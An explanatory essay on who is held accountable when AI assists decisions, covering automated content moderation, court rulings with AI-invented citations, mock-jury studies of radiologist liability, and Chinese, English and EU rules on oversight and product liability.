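When the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer moderators at work in spring 2020, it let software remove videos that people would normally have checked. It removed more than 11 million videos in three months, nearly twice as many as in the previous three, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. These increases were partly due to YouTube's choice to accept more wrongful removals so that it would miss fewer violations, and not only to the lack of people. The software was also far weaker than today's.

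Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar cited in the Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* ("A Glossy Picture of Transparency"). Meta says its new approach led to fewer mistakes, at first in the United States. That is probably true, but a company can make fewer mistakes by removing less, without becoming more accurate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. If it cuts right and wrong removals alike by 74%, it will make only 26 mistakes, but one in ten removals will still be wrong, and it will leave up 666 violations that it used to remove.

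To tell whether accuracy improved, we would need the share of wrong removals before and after the change. Meta first published this figure worldwide for the third quarter of 2025, when about one removal in ten was wrong. It said the rate stayed about the same in the fourth quarter, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

The evidence on violations that stayed up is mixed. Meta's estimates of how often people saw nudity and graphic violence rose on both platforms in the third quarter of 2025, as did its estimate for bullying on Facebook. Better reviewer training may explain much of the increases, as Meta says. In the following months, graphic violence on Facebook fell from about 0.2% of views to 0.15%, after Meta adjusted its detection software.

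TikTok and Meta have also cut their moderation staff. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its latest report. Meta went from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between March 2026 and its next report, according to Social Media Today. TikTok had made its cuts by the end of 2025, and it added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026. Despite the cuts, it judged 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 to be accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok's own figures therefore show no sign that it removes posts carelessly. However, when Appeals Centre Europe reviewed TikTok decisions to leave up reported hate speech, it overturned 83% of them, a higher share than for any other platform. This suggests that the main concern after staff cuts is harmful posts that platforms fail to remove, though the Centre has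 no comparable figure from before the cuts.

Meta found in a test that the latest language models were better than both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common trick among scammers. In the company's other tests, language models also made fewer errors than people overall. Software is well suited to detecting impersonation because it can compare the account with the celebrity's real one, and the answer seldom depends on what someone meant. Keeping people in charge of tasks like this would probably lead to more scams.

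Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much forbidden content people see. AI could label far larger samples than people can, which would be especially useful in small languages. But if the model that measures violations misses the same coded insults as the model that removes content, the estimate will fall and moderation will seem to have improved. Meta could guard against this by having speakers of each language label a random part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels, and by publishing how often their labels differ from the AI's.

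## Cases, legal rules and mock-jury studies on who is accountable

A user whose post is removed rarely learns whether a person reviewed it, let alone who did. But a court ruling carries a judge's name, so when it contains errors from an AI system, readers can easily identify at least one person who should have caught them.

### Two rulings with invented material

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and quoted phrases that don't appear in the law. It also cited declarations from four people who, as an appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". After the state objected on 22 July, Wingate's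 court replaced the order with a corrected version, backdated it to 20 July and called the problems clerical.

That summer Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a securities lawsuit because it contained invented quotations. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges about AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025), Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had skipped their offices' usual review, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight".

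These explanations are believable, but both judges signed the final rulings (The Washington Times, 2025). Anyone who knew the Mississippi case and read the order should have noticed 11 unfamiliar plaintiffs. Neals has since written an AI policy for his staff. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before it reaches him, according to Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025).

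A second reader may not catch every error. Wingate's corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that doesn't exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025 (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Whoever corrected the order probably concentrated on the errors the state had listed. Software that looks up every citation would catch an invented case more reliably than a clerk who reads the draft for sense, but someone would still have to check that the real cases support the ruling.

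On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued after the first order, and gave the case to a different judge. In its opinion, the court called the proceedings "a botch job" but imposed no sanction on Wingate. At the hearing, one of the appeal judges had asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't influenced the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That would be hard to establish for any ruling, because a judge who has read a false citation can't easily say what they would have thought without it.

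Some of the consequences fell on the teachers, students and parents who had sued, although the errors weren't theirs. The state can enforce the law again while the plaintiffs argue their case before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway, since the appeals court also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent.

In both cases, the parties found the errors and had the resources to object. Grassley worries that the truth might never have come out if one side had been poor or had no lawyer. We can therefore infer little from two known cases about how many other rulings contain invented material. Wingate had removed his original order from public access, and the appeals court could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a later filing. The court said it was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have it.

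### How courts treat lawyers who do the same

Lawyers often face harsher consequences. In 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In New York, a judge ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In another case, a Mississippi court disqualified all four lawyers (Embry, 2026, *A Pox On Everyone's House*).

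Government lawyers make these mistakes too. In July 2026, a federal judge rebuked the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, over a filing that cited a non-existent case and was probably written with AI. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026) reports that the judge did not rule out sanctions.

In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, a speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley objected to a double standard for lawyers and judges. He said "the buck stops with" judges, who put their names on their orders, just as a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a junior colleague.

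There is a good reason to punish judges less readily than lawyers. If officials could fine judges for bad rulings, they could also pressure judges whose rulings they disliked. American law therefore protects judges from claims for damages over their rulings, and people who disagree with a ruling normally have to appeal. But a penalty for signing a draft without checking it would threaten judicial independence much less, because signing an unchecked draft isn't an interpretation of the law. A public rebuke is also a serious matter for Wingate, who has been a judge for 41 years.

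### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued in *The responsibility gap* that a person can fairly be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. We normally blame the operator if a machine works as its manual describes and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Matthias argued that neither can fairly be held responsible for the actions of a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions".

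One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He rejected the simple solution of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places where no expert is available.

The argument applies less well to most of the systems that now check or draft decisions. Hospitals and courts that have experts use AI to save time, so the question is whether the experts get enough time to check its output. Companies usually test a fixed version of a model before releasing it. They can't predict each mistake, but they can estimate how often mistakes will happen and decide whether that rate is acceptable. Matthias himself accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky machine without a proper warning.

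*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more broadly that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. Societies already share the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance without blaming anyone. This can provide compensation, but a defendant who has spent an extra year in prison may also want an explanation and a change in procedure, which insurance doesn't provide.

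Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a different problem, in which people blame someone who had little control. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person operating the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology instead.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tanks, and the instruments the operators relied on were misleading. Managers had also ignored a filter that had caused trouble for weeks. As is typical of the cases Elish describes, the operators did make mistakes, but the blame fell on them instead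 of the people who designed the controls and ran the plant.

Wingate had the authority to reject the draft, could have checked its citations and chose how his office worked, so neither description fits him. The Cigna doctors who allegedly denied claims after an average of 1.2 seconds are closer to a moral crumple zone, since the company built the process they used. They still bear some responsibility if they knew what they were signing and could have refused to sign.

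### Blame for obeying and for ignoring an alert

When software checks a professional, it can expose them to blame in two ways:

| | The professional follows the alert | The professional ignores the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is right | The alert prevents an error | Someone is harmed, and there is a record of the warning |
| The alert is wrong | Someone is harmed by a decision the professional could have refused to change | The professional prevents an error |

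When harm results, a court can hold a professional responsible for ignoring a correct alert or for following a wrong one, because the professional made the final decision. Ignoring a correct alert is usually harder to defend, because the patient's lawyer can point to a written warning. A doctor who followed a wrong alert can at least say that the software recommended it.

According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. In the German screening study, radiologists rejected about half of the safety-net alerts, and most of these rejections were probably right. But if a woman whose alert was rejected turns out to have had cancer, it may be possible to show that software marked the spot and a radiologist dismissed it. The other rejections will look irrelevant in her case, even though they explain why the radiologist had learned to doubt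 the alerts.

A record can also protect the professional. After the infant's death at Penda's clinics, nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the red alerts. A complete log might have cleared the clinician if someone had blamed them for ignoring the alerts.

People who check software's decisions risk being held accountable for ones they had no time to examine. A judge in Shenzhen has on average roughly two hours and 40 minutes for each case, including any check of an AI-written draft, and is accountable for life for the quality of the ruling. A content moderator with 50 seconds for a video may lose points for a mistake that someone with ten minutes would have avoided. The organisation benefits from the speed in both cases, while the reviewer bears much of the risk.

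Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for AI errors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Mock juries and missed brain bleeds

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask ordinary people to judge hypothetical cases. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's conclusion that a radiologist could be worse off missing something AI has found than missing it without AI.

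In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The share was about 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and about 50% when AI had missed it too. The difference of six percentage points between using no AI and using AI that missed the bleed could easily be due to chance. An AI that found the bleed therefore hurt the radiologist's defence much more than one that missed it helped. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

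Radiologists may still be legally safer with AI, because the software may prevent the error that leads to a lawsuit. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten bleeds, each patient sues, and 56% win. The radiologist loses 5.6 cases on average. Now suppose AI flags eight of the ten and the radiologist heeds six of those alerts. The two patients whose alerts the radiologist didn't heed have a 73% chance of winning, and the two whose bleeds the AI also missed have a 50% chance, for an average of about 2.5 lost cases. With these figures, heeding just two of the eight alerts is enough for the radiologist to lose fewer cases on average than without AI.

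Radiologists' fear of disagreeing with AI may still harm patients. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the research, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Radiologists may therefore order further tests they consider unnecessary. If one alert in 11 is correct, a radiologist who acts on all 11 sends ten healthy people for tests to find one person with the disease.

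### Reading the scan twice

The same researchers tested whether a different procedure would protect the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with signs of a stroke. The AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleed worse and suffered permanent brain damage.

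In one version of the story, the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI result, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist looked once before seeing the result and again afterwards, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so, a difference of 22 percentage points (plausible range about 11 to 33). The lower figure is close to what the researchers had found for a radiologist who used no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

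The second version included both an extra look and an independent first opinion, so the researchers can't tell which made the difference. Participants may have seen either as a sign of care. But in the laboratory experiments, recording an opinion first did little to stop radiologists from following wrong advice. A hospital that adopts this procedure could therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk more than it reduces their errors, while taking up radiologists' time.

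Short written stories are also a limited guide to real trials, because jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence before deciding, and the participants in these experiments did neither. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, but the results could still influence those settlements, since lawyers negotiate partly based on what they think a jury would do.

### When AI recommends unusual treatment

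A doctor faces a harder choice when AI recommends something other than the usual treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed by a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice.

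The researchers surveyed American adults, who could serve on a jury, and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. They also surveyed German adults for comparison. Participants rated whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| AI recommended | Dose the doctor gave | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
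|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Non-standard dose | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard dose | Non-standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Americans rated the same non-standard dose 0.42 points higher if AI had recommended it, and German physicians rated it 0.76 points higher. German adults rated it about the same either way. All three groups gave the lowest rating to a doctor who rejected the standard dose when AI had recommended it. These ratings make sense if AI advice works like a colleague's second opinion, which can support an unusual decision but makes a standard one harder to reject.

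Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. That fits the American data, in which accepting and rejecting such advice got nearly the same rating. For German physicians, the margin of error is wide enough to allow for a sizeable preference for accepting it. The researchers decided in advance to treat quite large differences as equivalent, so their test doesn't show whether such a preference exists.

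All the averages are above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant found even the lowest-rated doctor fairly reasonable. A difference of half a point may not change many verdicts. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and people may judge doctors differently for overruling today's far more capable systems.

### Rules that make a judge or doctor responsible

In March 2026, the president of China's Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must remain an assistant and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026)). The rule is clear: a judge can't tell a defendant that the software decided the sentence, and a developer can't become an unofficial judge. But it doesn't give judges more time or make it safer for them to disagree with the software, and they remain responsible for the result even if the court raises caseloads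 and sends deviation alerts.

In England and Wales, a position statement from October 2026 also keeps judges fully accountable for any AI-generated material and requires them to verify it. AI may not decide cases or replace a judge's reasoning. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement also gives the judiciary as an institution a role in checking AI. A central group must assess each new tool before judges can use it, and judges may use only approved tools for judicial work. Trials have measured how much human checking the tools require.

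That last measurement could be the most useful part. If judges need 30 minutes to check an AI summary properly, the courts can include that time when they plan workloads, or drop the tool if checking takes longer than writing the summary by hand. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the judiciary's approach as "cautious but positive", which seems reasonable as long as the tools it adopts save time even after careful checking.

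American federal courts have struggled to agree on common rules for AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes the delay to concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI. Officials are moving towards shelving the project, but individual judges can make their own rules in the meantime. One New York judge whom Grassley praised requires lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they have personally checked their filings. That rule wouldn't have prevented either of the rulings withdrawn in 2025, because the errors came from the judges' own offices.

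A common rule for judges could avoid the problem of definition by requiring someone in the judge's office to confirm, before the judge signs an order, that every cited case exists and every quotation is accurate. An invented citation does the same damage whether a chatbot or an intern produced it.

Some American states have similar rules for insurers. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI deny care as medically unnecessary and leaves that decision to a physician or another qualified clinician. Arizona's rule, in force since mid-2026, goes further and requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. The Arizona wording is better, because a doctor who signs hundreds of denials at once can hardly claim to have reviewed them individually. But to enforce it, regulators need records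 of how long reviewers spend on each file. Neither law covers traditional Medicare, so neither applies to the WISeR pilot.

### European rules for developers and users of AI

The EU's AI Act divides oversight duties between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include software that helps judges research and apply the law, and much diagnostic software. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation using it must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

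These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for systems such as those used in courts and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The Act improves on rules that address only the reviewer, because a hospital that appoints an untrained doctor to supervise software would break the law before anything went wrong. But it doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs, and "support" could mean anything from a reduced workload to a help page. As Gitau points out, it also doesn't settle who is responsible when AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient. The clinician may have accepted the output too quickly, the developer may have released an overconfident model, and the hospital may have introduced it without safeguards.

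A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume part of what the injured person would otherwise have to prove.

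The directive also makes it harder to use doctors as a moral crumple zone. If defective software and a doctor both miss a tumour, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. It may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that.

The directive has large limits, though. An AI system can make a mistake without being defective, since no diagnostic tool is perfect. The directive also covers only injury, property damage and lost data, so it wouldn't help a defendant who received too long a sentence or a news outlet whose video disappeared before an election. A proposed AI liability directive would have made it easier to prove fault in some other cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

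### Making developers pay

Developers are often in the best position to prevent errors. They can test a model on thousands of cases, see where it fails and fix the problem for every hospital at once, while a doctor sees only their own patients. If developers have to pay for the harm their systems cause, they have a reason to do this work before selling them.

Courts have little precedent yet for holding companies responsible when language models they deploy or maintain give wrong medical advice. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* attributes this partly to disclaimers that tell users to consult a professional. Such a disclaimer makes sense in a consumer chatbot, but little sense in software sold to professionals to check their work. Patients may also struggle to prove what caused an error, because even experts can't always explain a model's output, as *Governing Artificial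 Intelligence in Radiology* notes.

Liability could also make the software worse. If a company pays for every missed cancer but never for a false alarm, it has a reason to lower the alert threshold. Suppose this raises the number of alerts from 100 to 500, but the number of correct alerts only from 50 to 55. The company would avoid five lawsuits, while doctors would have 395 more false alarms to dismiss and might start to dismiss correct alerts too. Courts could limit this by asking whether the developer chose a reasonable balance between misses and false alarms, instead of treating each miss as a defect.

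The organization using an AI system also makes some decisions that the developer doesn't control. Penda and Meta set their own thresholds, and a Chinese court may decide which cases count as similar. Whoever makes these decisions should answer for them, even if another company built the model.

### Making the employer pay for time to check

Suppose an insurer's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong, and each error costs patients $5,000. A doctor who spent 15 minutes on each file would catch eight of the ten errors. At $100 an hour, the checks would cost $25,000 and prevent $40,000 of harm, so they would be worthwhile.

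In an example with invented numbers, if patients can recover their losses only from the doctor, the insurer saves $25,000 by giving the doctor no time to check. The doctor can't fix this by working more carefully, because the insurer sets the quota. If the insurer has to pay for the harm, it comes out $15,000 ahead by giving the doctor enough time. The same reasoning applies whenever one party sets the workload and another signs the decisions.

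The law in many countries already makes employers pay for harm that their employees cause through carelessness at work. But some doctors are independent contractors, and content platforms often hire moderators through other companies, so the hospital or platform may not be liable. Users usually can't claim damages for a wrongly removed post. In courts, the government sets the caseload, and a person harmed by a bad ruling can rarely do more than appeal.

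Regulators could therefore place a direct duty on whoever sets the reviewers' workload. An organisation that relies on human review would have to measure how long a proper check takes, give reviewers that time and publish how often reviewers disagree with the software. Reviewers could meet a minimum time by leaving files open while doing something else, so regulators would also need to test whether reviewers catch errors. This would make review more expensive, and for minor decisions it may be better to let software decide openly and give people a good way to appeal. The Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach by allowing automatic removals but requiring qualified people to supervise complaints.

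### Letting the affected person see the log

Someone who wants to challenge an AI-assisted decision first has to know that AI was involved, and defence lawyers in Shanghai often don't know. A useful log would include what the software recommended, when the person using it saw the recommendation, what they changed and how long they spent on the case. A patient could then tell whether a doctor had considered an alert and rejected it or had never opened it.

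The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, including some made with court software. That right doesn't normally cover AI in medical devices. An explanation is weaker evidence than a log because the organisation writes it after the dispute has begun.

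Doctors have reason to worry about open logs, because a single ignored warning can look damning to someone who doesn't know that the doctor received 40 others that day, most of them wrong. The log should therefore include the number of recent alerts and the share that were correct. Bernstein's participants became more lenient when they knew the software's error rate, so this context may make judgments fairer without hiding the warning. Courts would also have to protect other patients' privacy, which they could do by releasing totals instead of individual records.

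### The case for one responsible person, and the case against

The best argument for naming one person as accountable is that people can easily avoid shared responsibility. With Shanghai's 206 system, for example, everyone involved in a wrong sentence can blame someone else. A named judge or doctor knows that nobody else will catch an error, which may make them more careful. The affected person also knows whom to ask for reasons.

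Holding the named person accountable works well if they control their own work, as the two American judges did. The judges could not reasonably have blamed Perplexity or OpenAI, because each judge could have checked a handful of citations before signing. Making the developer share the blame for those rulings could encourage other judges to be careless.

But the named person may have no such control. Punishing a reviewer who had seconds to decide won't make the next reviewer faster, and replacing the reviewer leaves the quota in place. Punishment may also teach reviewers to agree with the software, because agreement is easier to defend. Few individuals can compensate thousands of people for an error that a system repeats across their cases.

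These arguments are mostly about different kinds of responsibility. One person can be responsible for explaining and correcting a decision while the organisation pays for the harm. A hospital could name the radiologist who made a diagnosis, compensate the patient itself and discipline the radiologist only for serious carelessness. The radiologist would still have a professional reputation to protect, though someone who never has to pay may take somewhat less care.

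To decide what counts as carelessness, the organisation would need to know whether a competent person could have caught the error in the time available. It could find out by planting similar errors among the cases its reviewers see. If colleagues with the same workload catch nine in ten, it is fair to ask the reviewer why they missed the original error, but if colleagues catch only two in ten, the organisation should question the manager who set the workload.
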